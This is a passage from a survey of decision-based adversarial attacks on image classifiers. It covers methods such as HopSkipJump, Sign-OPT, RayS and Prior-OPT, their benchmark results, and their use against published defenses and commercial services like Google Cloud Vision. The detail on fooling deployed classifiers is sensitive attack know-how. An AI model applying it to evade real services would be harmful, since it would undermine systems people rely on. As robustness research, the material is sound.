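Chen and colleagues derived the settings from theory, so a user has little to adjust. In round $t$ the first attempted step is the current distance divided by $\sqrt{t}$, and the number of random directions is $100\sqrt{t}$. The test distance $\delta$ is the current distance divided by the number of input values. Because $\delta$ is so small, the attack has to find the boundary very precisely. On a challenge image, each search would take about 21 halvings, and 1,000 queries would be enough for roughly five rounds.

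Even then, the boundary image lies slightly inside the wrong-label region, and more than half of the test points may get wrong labels. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average label from each label, where a wrong label is 1 and a correct one is −1. If 70 of 100 labels are wrong, the average is 0.4, so each wrong label counts as 0.6 and each correct one as −1.4.

Chen and colleagues compared the attack with the Boundary Attack and Opt-Attack on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. The table gives median L2 distances on ResNets.

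| Test | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt-Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,000 | 36.9 | 33.6 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 20,000 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,000 | 87.5 | 84.4 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 40.9 | 53.8 | 11.0 |

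After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, the untargeted distance corresponds to about 6 brightness levels per value, compared with 24 for the Boundary Attack. The targeted distance still corresponds to 47 levels, so targeted attacks without a surrogate model remained infeasible within the challenge's query limit.

A version for L∞ distance moves every value by the same amount, using only the signs of the estimated normal. With 1,000 queries, it kept all changes within 8 brightness levels for about 70% of CIFAR-10 images. The Boundary Attack, which minimizes L2 distance, needed 20,000 queries to achieve the same result.

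HopSkipJump works poorly on classifiers that return random labels near the boundary, because a single wrong label sends its binary search in the wrong direction. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to such classifiers. The challenge banned randomized classifiers, so its entrants never faced this problem.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

The accuracy of the estimated normal depends on the number of dimensions, $d$. Assume that the boundary is flat near the current image. A random direction of length 1 has, on average, a component of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ along the normal, ignoring its sign. The labels supply the signs, so these components all add up. The sideways parts mostly cancel, and their average shrinks to about $1/\sqrt{B}$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is then approximately

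$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+k}}, \qquad k = \frac{2B}{\pi d}$$

For a challenge image, which has 12,288 values, 100 queries give an expected cosine of about 0.07, eight times the 0.009 that a single random step typically has with a given direction. In a space of 300 dimensions, the size that csy530216 used in the challenge, 100 queries give about 0.42. Reaching 0.42 in the full space would take around 4,100 queries.

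The 0.42 figure assumes that the normal lies entirely inside the smaller space. If that space contains only half of the normal's length, the cosine drops to 0.21, which is still three times the value for the full space. The smaller space loses its advantage when it contains less than about 17% of the normal's length. A 300-dimensional space chosen at random would contain about 16%, so reducing the dimensions helps only an attacker who has some idea of what good perturbations look like.

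Making the random directions perpendicular to one another improves the estimate a little. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived the exact expected cosine with perpendicular directions, which is 0.46 in 300 dimensions. In 12,288 dimensions it is still 0.07, because random directions there are already nearly perpendicular.

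### Sign-OPT

Opt-Attack uses its queries mainly to measure $g(\theta)$, the distance to the boundary in direction $\theta$, which it does by binary search each time it slightly changes the direction. Sign-OPT, developed by the same group, checks only whether the distance grows or shrinks, which takes a single query, as Ma and colleagues explain. The attack queries the point at the old distance along the new direction. If the model still labels that point correctly, the boundary is farther away than before; otherwise, it is closer.

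On the two-pixel image, the direction (0.8, 0.6) meets the boundary at 0.417. Turning it slightly upward to (0.736, 0.677) and querying at the same distance gives a second pixel of 0.482. The label is wrong, so turning upward helps. The attack repeats this for many random changes $u_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta+\sigma u_i) - g(\theta)\big)\, u_i$$

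where $\sigma$ is the size of the change. It then moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction.

Discarding the size of each difference makes the estimate about 20% less accurate for the same number of random directions. But 200 queries can now measure 200 directions, compared with only about 20 for Opt-Attack. On a challenge image, this raises the expected cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients from about 0.04 to 0.10.

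Like HopSkipJump, the attack adds up random directions, each multiplied by a sign that takes one query to find, so the dimension limits both attacks in the same way.

### Smaller spaces and the shape of the boundary

Several later attacks kept HopSkipJump's method but restricted its search to a smaller space. One version of QEBA (2020) draws its random directions only from low-frequency patterns, which change gradually from pixel to pixel, and another draws them from small patterns enlarged to the size of the image.

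*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, published in December 2025, tests this idea directly. It introduces an attack called ARS-OPT and compares its results on ImageNet in the full space of 268,203 values and in a space of 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408. After 10,000 queries against an Inception-v4 network, the mean distance was 9.3 in the full space and 3.9 in the smaller one. The 2018 entrants had found the same effect. When Brunner and colleagues switched on their biases one at a time, smooth noise raised the success rate of targeted attacks after 15,000 queries from 33% to 57%, while surrogate gradients raised it only to 38%.

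Other attacks rely on geometry. GeoDA (2020) treats the decision boundary as flat near the image, so once it has estimated the boundary's normal, it can move from the original image straight along that normal. SurFree (2021) doesn't estimate the normal. It uses its queries to try new directions, with geometry determining where to search along each one.

CGBA (2023) searches along a semicircle, half of the circle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary image. Every other point on the circle is closer to the original than the current image is, so any misclassified image found there is an improvement. If the boundary is flat and the circle lies in a plane that contains the boundary's normal, the circle crosses the boundary at the closest adversarial point. On the two-pixel image, the circle through (0.3, 0.2) and (0.633, 0.45) crosses the boundary at (0.3, 0.45),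 the exact minimum. HopSkipJump was still 4% away after two rounds. On a real image, the estimated normal is rough and the boundary curves, so CGBA has to repeat the search many times.

### RayS and ADBA: searching for small L∞ distances

Strong perturbations under an L∞ limit usually change every pixel value by the full permitted amount, some up and some down, so RayS (2020) searches only over patterns of plus and minus signs. It starts with all signs positive, then flips the signs in one block of the image at a time and keeps a flip if it shortens the distance to the decision boundary. After trying every block, it halves the block size.

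Suppose an image has four values, and the label changes once $4a - b - 2c + e$ exceeds 0.4, where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$ are the changes to the four values. With all signs positive, the sum is twice the size of the change, so the boundary is at 0.2. The search goes as follows:

| Flip | Signs tried | Boundary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | − − − − | never reached | discard |
| First half | − − + + | never reached | discard |
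| Second half | + + − − | 0.1 | keep |
| Value 1 | − + − − | never reached | discard |
| Value 2 | + − − − | 0.067 | keep |
| Value 3 | + − + − | 0.2 | discard |
| Value 4 | + − − + | 0.05 | keep |

After seven flips, the attack has found the best of the 16 patterns. On a photograph, the early large blocks serve the same purpose as the coarse grids in the L2 attacks.

RayS still measures the distance to the boundary precisely whenever a flip helps. Wang, Zuo and colleagues pointed out in *ADBA* (2024) that an attacker choosing between two flips only needs to know which is better. Their attack tries both at the same distance. Suppose the current best distance is 0.2 and the two new patterns meet the boundary at 0.12 and 0.18. Both give a wrong label at 0.2 and the correct label at 0.1. At 0.15 only the first gives a wrong label, so the attack chooses it after six queries, and 0.15 becomes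 the new best distance. Locating both boundaries to within 0.001 would take about 16 queries.

A better choice of test distance saves more queries. If each pattern fools the model at that distance with probability $a$, independently of the other, exactly one of them does so with probability $2a(1-a)$. This probability reaches its maximum of one half when $a$ is one half. The attack should therefore test at the median of the likely boundary distances, where it will need two attempts on average, or four queries. In the experiments, this version used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries, which is close to the estimate even though the two patterns aren't really independent.

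Wang and colleagues attacked six ImageNet classifiers, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, with a budget of 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, RayS succeeded on 98.8% of images with a median of 721 queries, while the median version of ADBA succeeded on 99.3% with a median of 273. Across the six networks, about 90% of ADBA's attacks succeeded within 1,000 queries, compared with about 80% for RayS.

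In the same experiment, HopSkipJump had a success rate of only 12.7% on ResNet-50, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues reported a median L∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, so more than half of their images were well within the limit of 0.05. The newer test may have used HopSkipJump's L2 version or a network much harder to fool. The comparison with RayS is more reliable, because ADBA modifies RayS and both attacks minimize the same distance measure.

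### The return of surrogates

Two of the strongest recent attacks combine a label-only search with surrogate gradients, as the leaders of the challenge did. Deciding how much weight to give the surrogate is difficult. Brunner and Diehl fixed the weight in advance, while Ma and colleagues measure it during the attack.

Their first version, Prior-Sign-OPT, adds the surrogate's gradient to Sign-OPT's set of random directions and gives each direction a weight of plus or minus one. Because the weights are equal in size, the method makes poor use of a good surrogate. With 200 directions, even if the surrogate's gradient points exactly the right way, the cosine between the combined estimate and the true gradient is only $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07.

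The second version, Prior-OPT, treats the surrogates separately:

$$v^* = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \frac{g(\theta+\sigma p_i)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p_i \;+\; \frac{g(\theta+\sigma \bar v_\perp)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,\bar v_\perp$$

The $p_i$ are the directions from $s$ surrogates, adjusted to be perpendicular to one another. The attack combines the random directions into a single direction $\bar v_\perp$ using one-query signs. It then measures precisely how fast the distance changes along each $p_i$ and along $\bar v_\perp$, and weights each direction by the result. A useless surrogate gets a weight near zero, so it wastes only the queries used to measure it. On a challenge image with 100 random directions, adding a surrogate with a cosine of just 0.1 would raise the accuracy of the estimate from 0.07 to about 0.12.

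A surrogate helps more when it closely resembles the target. Ma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-101 with 1,000 queries per image, the challenge's budget. Sign-OPT reached a mean distance of 37.2, and Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 surrogate reached 18.4. Against a Swin Transformer, which has a very different design, the same surrogate lowered the distance only from 86.4 to 69.4. Using five surrogates of varied designs lowered it to 37.7.

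Starting from an adversarial example made on a surrogate model, as csy530216 did in 2018, still helps when the query budget is small. In an attack on another transformer, starting Prior-OPT this way reduced the distance after 1,000 queries from 42.8 to 29.1. After 10,000 queries, the distances were almost the same, at 5.2 and 5.0.

ARS-OPT and its surrogate version, PARS-OPT, add momentum. The attack keeps a running record $m_t$ of past movements and estimates the slope at a point between that record and the current direction:

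$$\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_t + \alpha_t\, m_t$$

Then it updates both $\theta_t$ and $m_t$. In theory, the remaining error after $T$ rounds falls in proportion to $1/T^2$, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. The proof covers an idealized version and assumes that $g$ is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. There is no reason to expect this of a neural network's boundary.

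The measured benefit of momentum varies. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, plain ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries (9.3 versus 8.8, where lower is better). In targeted attacks on Swin, it was far better after 20,000 queries (7.0 versus 20.0).

Work on attacks without surrogates continued into 2026. For example, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) aims to estimate gradient signs with fewer queries.

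### The attacks compared

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* gives one of the broadest comparisons under equal conditions, covering 13 earlier attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the mean L2 distances for some of them in untargeted attacks. A distance of 10 corresponds to about 5 brightness levels per color value on Inception-v4 and about 6.6 on Swin, which takes smaller images.

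| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| Evolutionary attack | 0 | 42.7 | 10.8 | 49.2 | 15.7 |
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| SurFree | 0 | 38.5 | 13.8 | 34.3 | 13.1 |
| GeoDA | 0 | 20.1 | 9.7 | 36.9 | 19.1 |
| QEBA | 0 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
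| CGBA-H | 0 | 15.1 | 4.1 | 29.2 | 7.8 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller space | 0 | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 1 | 28.4 | 14.2 | 29.4 | 14.1 |
| Prior-OPT | 2 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

PARS-OPT is the best untargeted attack in the table, but most of its advantage over methods without surrogates is at low query counts. On Inception-v4, QEBA nearly matches it by 10,000 queries. QEBA, which is five years old, also beats the new surrogate-free method there at both budgets. The order of those two reverses on Swin, so a ranking based on either network alone would have been misleading.

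The two attacks that grew out of challenge entries still perform fairly well at 2,000 queries. At that point the biased Boundary Attack is well ahead of HopSkipJump, but by 10,000 queries it has fallen behind. This may be because it relies on the surrogate model equally throughout the search, even after the surrogate has stopped helping.

Surrogates help less in targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT in the smaller space reached 7.4 without a surrogate and 8.3 with two. A likely reason, which Ma and colleagues describe, is that a direction that leads to the chosen class in the target model may lead to another class in the surrogate. JeromeR's targeted entry had the same problem in 2018.

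These figures use different images and networks than the challenge did, so they can't show how the newer attacks would have placed in it. They also come from the inventors of ARS-OPT, who chose the settings for every attack. The 2021 survey *Back in Black* places HopSkipJump ahead of the Boundary Attack and Opt-Attack, as Chen and colleagues also found.

### Targeted attacks and adversarially trained models

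A targeted L∞ attack must first find a pattern of signs that leads to the chosen class, and most patterns never do. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested directions on an ImageNet network. Directions made from a photograph of the chosen class reached that class 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions made from photographs of other classes.

GuidedRay therefore starts from such a photograph. It alters the photograph by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colors, then records for each value whether the altered photograph is brighter or darker than the original image. It tests the resulting pattern of signs with a single query, at the same L2 distance from the original as the altered photograph. It repeats this with new alterations until a pattern works, then refines that pattern with RayS's block flips.

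Varying the photograph matters because similar patterns tend to fail together. In one CIFAR-10 test, at least one pattern from a set of 200 very similar ones worked in 73% of trials. With a varied set, at least one worked in 98% of trials, although the share of individual patterns that worked was almost the same.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, including one trained with TRADES, the method that won the challenge's defense track. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images for which each attack made the network output a randomly chosen wrong label within 5,000 queries, while changing each pixel value by at most 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels. Bounce and the Tangent Attack are two other geometric methods.

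| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tangent Attack | 51.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Bounce | 69.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GuidedRay | 81.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

In absolute terms, very little of the progress carries over to the robust networks, where GuidedRay leads HopSkipJump by fewer than five percentage points, compared with 29 on the ordinary network. Its relative lead is larger, with more than four times as many successes as HopSkipJump on the robust networks and 1.6 times as many on the ordinary one.

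Extra queries also hardly helped the older attacks against the network with standard adversarial training. HopSkipJump's success rate on that network rose from 0.9% after 500 queries to 1.2% after 5,000. On the ordinary network, it rose from 3.5% to 51.8%.

The low rates don't prove that the attacks are weak. On a robust network, many images may have no adversarial example of the chosen class within 8 levels, so no attack could succeed on them. GuidedRay's result shows that the other attacks missed some adversarial examples, but not how many are still unfound.

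An earlier test by Chen and colleagues suggests that label-only attacks can come close to gradient attacks on such models. Against an adversarially trained digit classifier, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images within an L∞ distance of 0.3 after 50,000 queries, while an iterative gradient attack with full access to the model succeeded on 7.4%. However, the query budget was large, and digits are much simpler than photographs.

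Like JeromeR and Petuum-CMU in 2018, later researchers used robust surrogates against robust targets. Ma and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates in their tests on adversarially trained ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models, and Prior-OPT did best with two of these surrogates. PARS-OPT also used an adversarially trained surrogate, and its reported distances were smaller than those of earlier methods on two kinds of robust ImageNet model.

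### Attacks written by programs

Researchers have also automated attack design. *AutoDA* (2022) searched at random through programs built from a fixed list of mathematical operations. In *L-AutoDA* (2024), Guo, Liu and colleagues replaced the random search with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model.

The researchers fixed the outer loop of a random-walk attack, which proposes a new image, queries the attacked model, and keeps the image if the model labels it wrongly and it is closer to the original. The language model wrote only the function that proposes the image. Each of 20 generations had ten candidate functions. A test program ran each candidate on eight CIFAR-10 images with 8,000 queries per image and measured the average distance from the originals. The language model then combined or altered the better candidates to produce the next generation.

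The best function of the last generation was

$$x = x_1 + s\Big(D + \frac{D}{N}\Big) + s\Big(n + s\,\frac{n}{N}\Big)$$

Here $x_1$ is the current image, $D$ is the difference between the original and the current image, $n$ is random noise, $N$ is the larger of the lengths of $D$ and $n$, and $s$ is a step size that shrinks or grows with the success rate. On a CIFAR-10 image the noise has a length of about 55, so both terms divided by $N$ are tiny, and the formula is roughly a small move toward the original plus random noise, tested with one query. The Boundary Attack has the same two components, and csy530216 had already combined them in a single query in 2018.

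On 1,000 images, the function reached an average distance of 0.34 after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.45 for the Boundary Attack and 0.90 for HopSkipJump. It brought 80% of images within a distance of 0.5, compared with 66% for the Boundary Attack. After 2,500 queries, the function's success rate was zero and the Boundary Attack's was 15%. The function did worse at this stage because the selection process scored only the distance after 8,000 queries.

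HopSkipJump again does much worse here than in its inventors' tests. Guo and colleagues report a median of 1.25 after 5,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, while Chen and colleagues, who invented the attack, reported 0.21. The networks and starting images differ, but a sixfold gap suggests that the settings didn't suit the attack. The comparison shows that a language model could improve on the Boundary Attack in this experiment, but the language model's win over HopSkipJump is doubtful. GPT-3.5 was also far weaker than the language models of 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a current model could design.

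### How much the challenge contributed

Many of the main ideas came from outside the challenge. Cheng and colleagues published Opt-Attack in July 2018, the month the challenge opened, and Sign-OPT, RayS and ADBA all build on its search over directions. Chen and colleagues took their approach from gradient-free optimization. They cite the biased Boundary Attack but present their method as an alternative that needs no surrogate. They also thank Nicolas Papernot, one of the challenge's organizers, for feedback, so the groups were in contact, but this doesn't show that the contest prompted the work.

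Several groups also came to prefer smooth perturbations at about the same time. Brunner and colleagues name two groups besides their own that were using similar ideas.

The Boundary Attack, which came from the organizers' own research, had far more influence than any challenge entry. Nearly every later paper treats it as the starting point, but it appeared seven months before the contest opened, so its influence is not evidence that the competition shaped the field.

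The challenge's influence is clearest in attacks that combine surrogate models with a label-only search. The biased Boundary Attack was an early example, and Ma and colleagues designed Prior-OPT partly to fix that attack's main weakness, the fixed weight it gives the surrogate's gradient. Shuyu Cheng, of the challenge team csy530216, co-wrote both the Prior-OPT paper and the paper on ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT. Cheng is therefore one link between the 2018 entries and the strongest untargeted attack in the comparison above.

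Other entrants also kept working on decision-based attacks. Yinpeng Dong, the other member of csy530216, co-wrote AutoDA, the forerunner of the attacks designed by language models. Yucheng Shi, whose team came fourth, published a label-only attack on vision transformers in 2022. The contest gave these researchers an early reason to make attacks work within 1,000 queries, when published label-only methods still needed tens of thousands or more. They might have done the same work without a competition, since many researchers were already studying attacks on neural networks in 2018.

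## Uses of decision-based attacks since 2018: checking defenses and testing deployed services

Outside the challenge, researchers have used decision-based attacks to check whether published defenses are as robust as reported, and to test commercial services that return little more than a label. Researchers checking a defense usually have the whole model and could use gradients instead. In that case, a label-only attack is worth running only if it finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

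### Adversarial training on digits, attacked again

A label-only attack found such examples in May 2018, two months before the challenge opened. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) re-examined the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Mądry's group had also measured the classifier's L2 robustness, reporting a median distance above 5. Schott's group, which included three of the challenge's organizers, ran a wide range of attacks on this network and several others.

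The table gives median L2 distances for three of the networks. The binarized network turns every pixel fully black or white before classifying the digit.

| Attack | What it uses | Ordinary network | Mądry network | Binarized network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | gradients | 1.2 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Multi-step gradient attack | gradients | 1.1 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| DeepFool with estimated gradients | scores | 1.3 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
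| Pointwise Attack | labels | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Best attack on each image | all of these and others | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The Mądry network appeared at least four times as robust as the ordinary one under the two gradient attacks. The Boundary Attack reduced its median distance to 1.4, slightly above the ordinary network's 1.1. Spread evenly over a digit image, a distance of 1.4 changes each pixel by about 13 brightness levels, compared with 44 for the better gradient attack. Within a distance of 1.5, the network kept 88% accuracy under the multi-step gradient attack but only 37% under the Boundary Attack. Combining all the attacks lowered accuracy slightly further, to 35%.

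The Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues introduced in the same paper, also did better than every attack that used real or estimated gradients. It tries to change as few pixels as possible rather than to keep the L2 distance small. Measured by the number of changed pixels, the Mądry network was the least robust of the six tested, with a median of 4 pixels compared with 9 for the ordinary network.

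None of this refuted the main result of Mądry and colleagues. The network still classified 88% of digits correctly against all the L∞ attacks combined, within the L∞ limit of 0.3 that they had trained it for. But its apparent L2 robustness came mostly from weak attacks.

The opposite failure occurred on the binarized network, where the Boundary Attack needed a distance of 3.3 and gradient attacks needed about 1.0. A researcher who trusted the label-only result would have overstated robustness more than threefold. A likely reason is that a pixel affects this network only when it crosses the halfway point between black and white. Moving four pixels by 0.5 each gives an L2 distance of 1.0, but the Boundary Attack changes all the pixels a little at a time, and most of those changes have no effect. The gap was even larger on a binarized version of the group's own proposed defense, where the Boundary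 Attack needed 6.0 and a score-based attack needed 1.4.

### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues recommended in their 2019 guidelines that anyone proposing a defense try at least one gradient-free attack and at least one label-only attack. Score-based attacks can fail if the defense rounds or thresholds its scores. Label-only attacks are much slower, but a defense has fewer ways to block them by accident.

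The guidelines treat such attacks mainly as a way to detect gradient masking, and they recommend comparing results image by image as well as on average. Suppose a gradient attack fools a model on 70 of 100 images and a label-only attack fools it on 60. These averages look normal because the attack with more information does better. But if the gradient attack failed on 15 of those 60 images, the two attacks together fool the model on at least 85 images, and its robust accuracy is at most 15% instead of 30%. The researcher can also start with those 15 images when looking for the fault in the gradient attack.

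This comparison is informative only if the label-only attack runs long enough. According to the guidelines, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps at an L∞ limit of 8/255, while attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise.

They also warned about randomized models, which at the time were the most common kind of model to defeat gradient-free attacks. An evaluator with full access to the model can fix the random choices, confirm that the attack works on the resulting deterministic model, and then gradually turn the randomness back on.

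### Thirteen defenses in 2020

By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke or substantially weakened all thirteen defenses they selected from leading conferences. Wieland Brendel was one of the paper's three main authors.

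The strongest case for label-only testing comes from a defense called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps the $k$ largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. If a layer's outputs are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.20 and $k$ is 1, the next layer receives (0.50, 0, 0). Raising the second output by 0.02 changes that to (0, 0.51, 0). Tiny changes to an image therefore make the network's scores jump, and the gradient describes only how the scores change between jumps.

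This defense was meant to make gradients useless. Its inventors tested it with transferred perturbations, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, arguing that transfer attacks are often weak because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside, whereas a decision-based attack run to convergence can match a gradient attack. They called the lack of score-based and decision-based tests the biggest concern about the original evaluation.

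However, they broke the defense with estimated gradients rather than a label-only attack. They averaged over 20,000 random perturbations of the image to estimate a gradient for the wider neighborhood around it, then followed that gradient for 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from the reported 13.1% to 0% for a network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for one with adversarial training. A good label-only attack would probably have revealed the weakness earlier, but the study includes no figures for one.

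ME-Net, another of the thirteen defenses, shows how a label-only test can give false reassurance. It randomly deletes many of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its inventors reported that it withstood the Boundary Attack and a score-based attack, but Tramèr and colleagues gave these results little weight because both attacks work poorly against randomized defenses. A gradient attack that averaged over 40 random deletions at each step reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. On an adversarially trained version, the gradient attack reduced accuracy from 50% to 32%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

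Tramèr and colleagues tried an even simpler label-only attack, random perturbations, on a digit classifier that generates several random explanations of each image and compares them. After a few thousand attempts, its accuracy was below 50%. The classifier's own randomness made it mislabel even an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time, so submitting the same digit repeatedly would eventually have "fooled" it. The attack had exposed a real flaw, though more in the classifier's reliability than in its robustness to small changes. A gradient attack aimed at the most important part of the classifier's score then brought accuracy below 5%.

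Two of the other attacks used ideas from decision-based methods. A gradient attack with better settings and several restarts lowered the accuracy of a group of networks trained to make different predictions from 48% to 7%. The researchers then switched to another attack. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary toward the original, but it uses gradients to choose its steps. Repeated runs lowered accuracy to 0%.

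The second borrowed method was used against a defense that rejects suspicious images using two tests. Tramèr and colleagues used gradients to make an adversarial image that the network classified with high confidence. They then moved it back toward the original by binary search, choosing each move based on which test had failed. JeromeR's untargeted attack in the challenge had similarly combined gradients and binary search.

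### How much a label-only check is worth

When Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, they argued that decision-based attacks matched real conditions better than score-based ones and might work better against gradient masking, built-in randomness and robust training. Critics say these attacks are slow, fail on noisy classifiers and add little once a researcher has adapted a gradient attack to the defense. The disagreement is about emphasis, since Brendel also helped write the guidelines and the 2020 study.

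The claim that decision-based attacks are immune to gradient masking has held up best, as the Boundary Attack's success against defensive distillation illustrates. But a decision-based attack can still fail for other reasons, as it did on the binarized digits.

The claim about randomness has held up least well. The Boundary Attack keeps an image after a single wrong label, so random errors can easily mislead it. Suppose a noisy classifier mislabels a certain kind of image 10% of the time, and the attack tries 25 of them. The chance of at least one wrong label is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or 93%. The attack then continues from an image that the classifier usually gets right. An evaluator who controls the model can fix the randomness, as the guidelines suggest, and PopSkipJump was designed for noisy labels. Even so, *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*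 (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) cites two studies in which small amounts of random noise hindered all the label-only attacks of the time.

That noise may help protect a service that outsiders can only query, but it can mislead a researcher measuring robustness, because it makes the attack fail without moving the decision boundary far.

The slowness of decision-based attacks matters less than it did. Running 100,000 queries on each of 1,000 images takes 100 million passes through the network, or about 28 hours at 1,000 passes per second. Checking 100 images would take less than three hours. Newer attacks also need far fewer queries. A small sample is enough to suggest that a defense has a problem, though not to measure robust accuracy precisely.

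Decision-based attacks can help researchers notice that a gradient attack is failing, which they must do before they can repair it. Mądry and colleagues had no obvious reason to doubt their L2 result until the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples at less than a third of the distance. The strongest objection to this use is that none of the thirteen successful attacks in the 2020 study relied on labels alone. Once the researchers understood why gradients were failing, they could repair the gradient attack, and the repaired attack was faster and stronger.

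A score-based attack can often reveal the same problem with fewer queries, and AutoAttack includes a score-based attack for this purpose but no label-only attack. In Schott's tests on the Mądry network, however, the best score-based attack still needed a distance of 3.4. This is a good reason to run one converged label-only attack alongside adapted gradient attacks, but not to use it as the main measure of robustness.

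*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes decision-based attacks as a test of a qualitatively different vulnerability from the one gradient-based attacks test. The two kinds of attack do need different access, since a service can hide its gradients but has to return some answer. However, both look for the same misclassified images near the original, so the description is misleading about the model itself.

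The argument about real conditions applies to deployed services rather than published defenses. Brendel and colleagues gave the example of filters for explicit images, which attackers might want to fool. Testing the argument requires systems that the researchers did not build.

### Google Cloud Vision

The Boundary Attack had already fooled two Clarifai services. Brunner and Diehl tried their biased version of it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that describes an image with a list of labels and confidence scores. They used only the label names, not the scores.

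The researchers did not know which labels the service could return, and many of those labels overlapped. An attack that required the label "bear" could fail whenever the service returned "grizzly bear". They solved this by writing their own yes-or-no test and treating it as part of the model. For an altered image of a person to count as a bear, the first label had to contain the word "bear", and no label could contain "person", "face", "facial expression" or "skin".

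After 346 queries, the service returned only "Bear", "Carnivore" and "Grizzly Bear" for the altered photograph. In a second test, the researchers tried to hide the pedestrians in a street scene, for which the service had originally returned "Pedestrian" with 91% confidence. To succeed, they had to remove "pedestrian" and related words such as "walking" and "head" from the list of labels. After 1,000 queries, the challenge's limit, the list contained only vehicle types and the word "Fun".

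Brunner and colleagues judged both changes small enough to fool an unsuspecting person, although the noise in the bear example was still visible. They published one image for each test and no success rate, so the results show that a few hundred queries can be enough, but not how often. The word list also gave the attack more information than the single label in the challenge, even though the test reduced the list to one bit per query.

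### What happens to an image before the model sees it

Most services crop, resize or compress an uploaded image before classifying it. Sitawarin and colleagues found that this makes standard label-only attacks much less effective. On an ImageNet classifier, one attack changed images by an average L2 distance of 3.7 when it could query the model directly, but 28.5 when an unknown processing step came first. More queries and careful tuning did not eliminate this difference.

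The simplest case is cropping. If a service crops a 256-by-256 image to its central 224 by 224 pixels, noise outside that area has no effect on the label but still counts toward the distance. Noise spread evenly over the whole image is 14% longer than the part that reaches the model (256/224 = 1.14). The measured increase was between 8% and 16%.

Resizing wastes far more. The table shows average distances in untargeted attacks. In the last row, the service shrinks a 1,024-by-1,024 image by keeping about one pixel in 21.

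| Processing before the model | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Cropping, unknown to the attacker | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Cropping, known to the attacker | 4.6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Resizing, unknown to the attacker | 21.2 | 24.8 | 16.5 |

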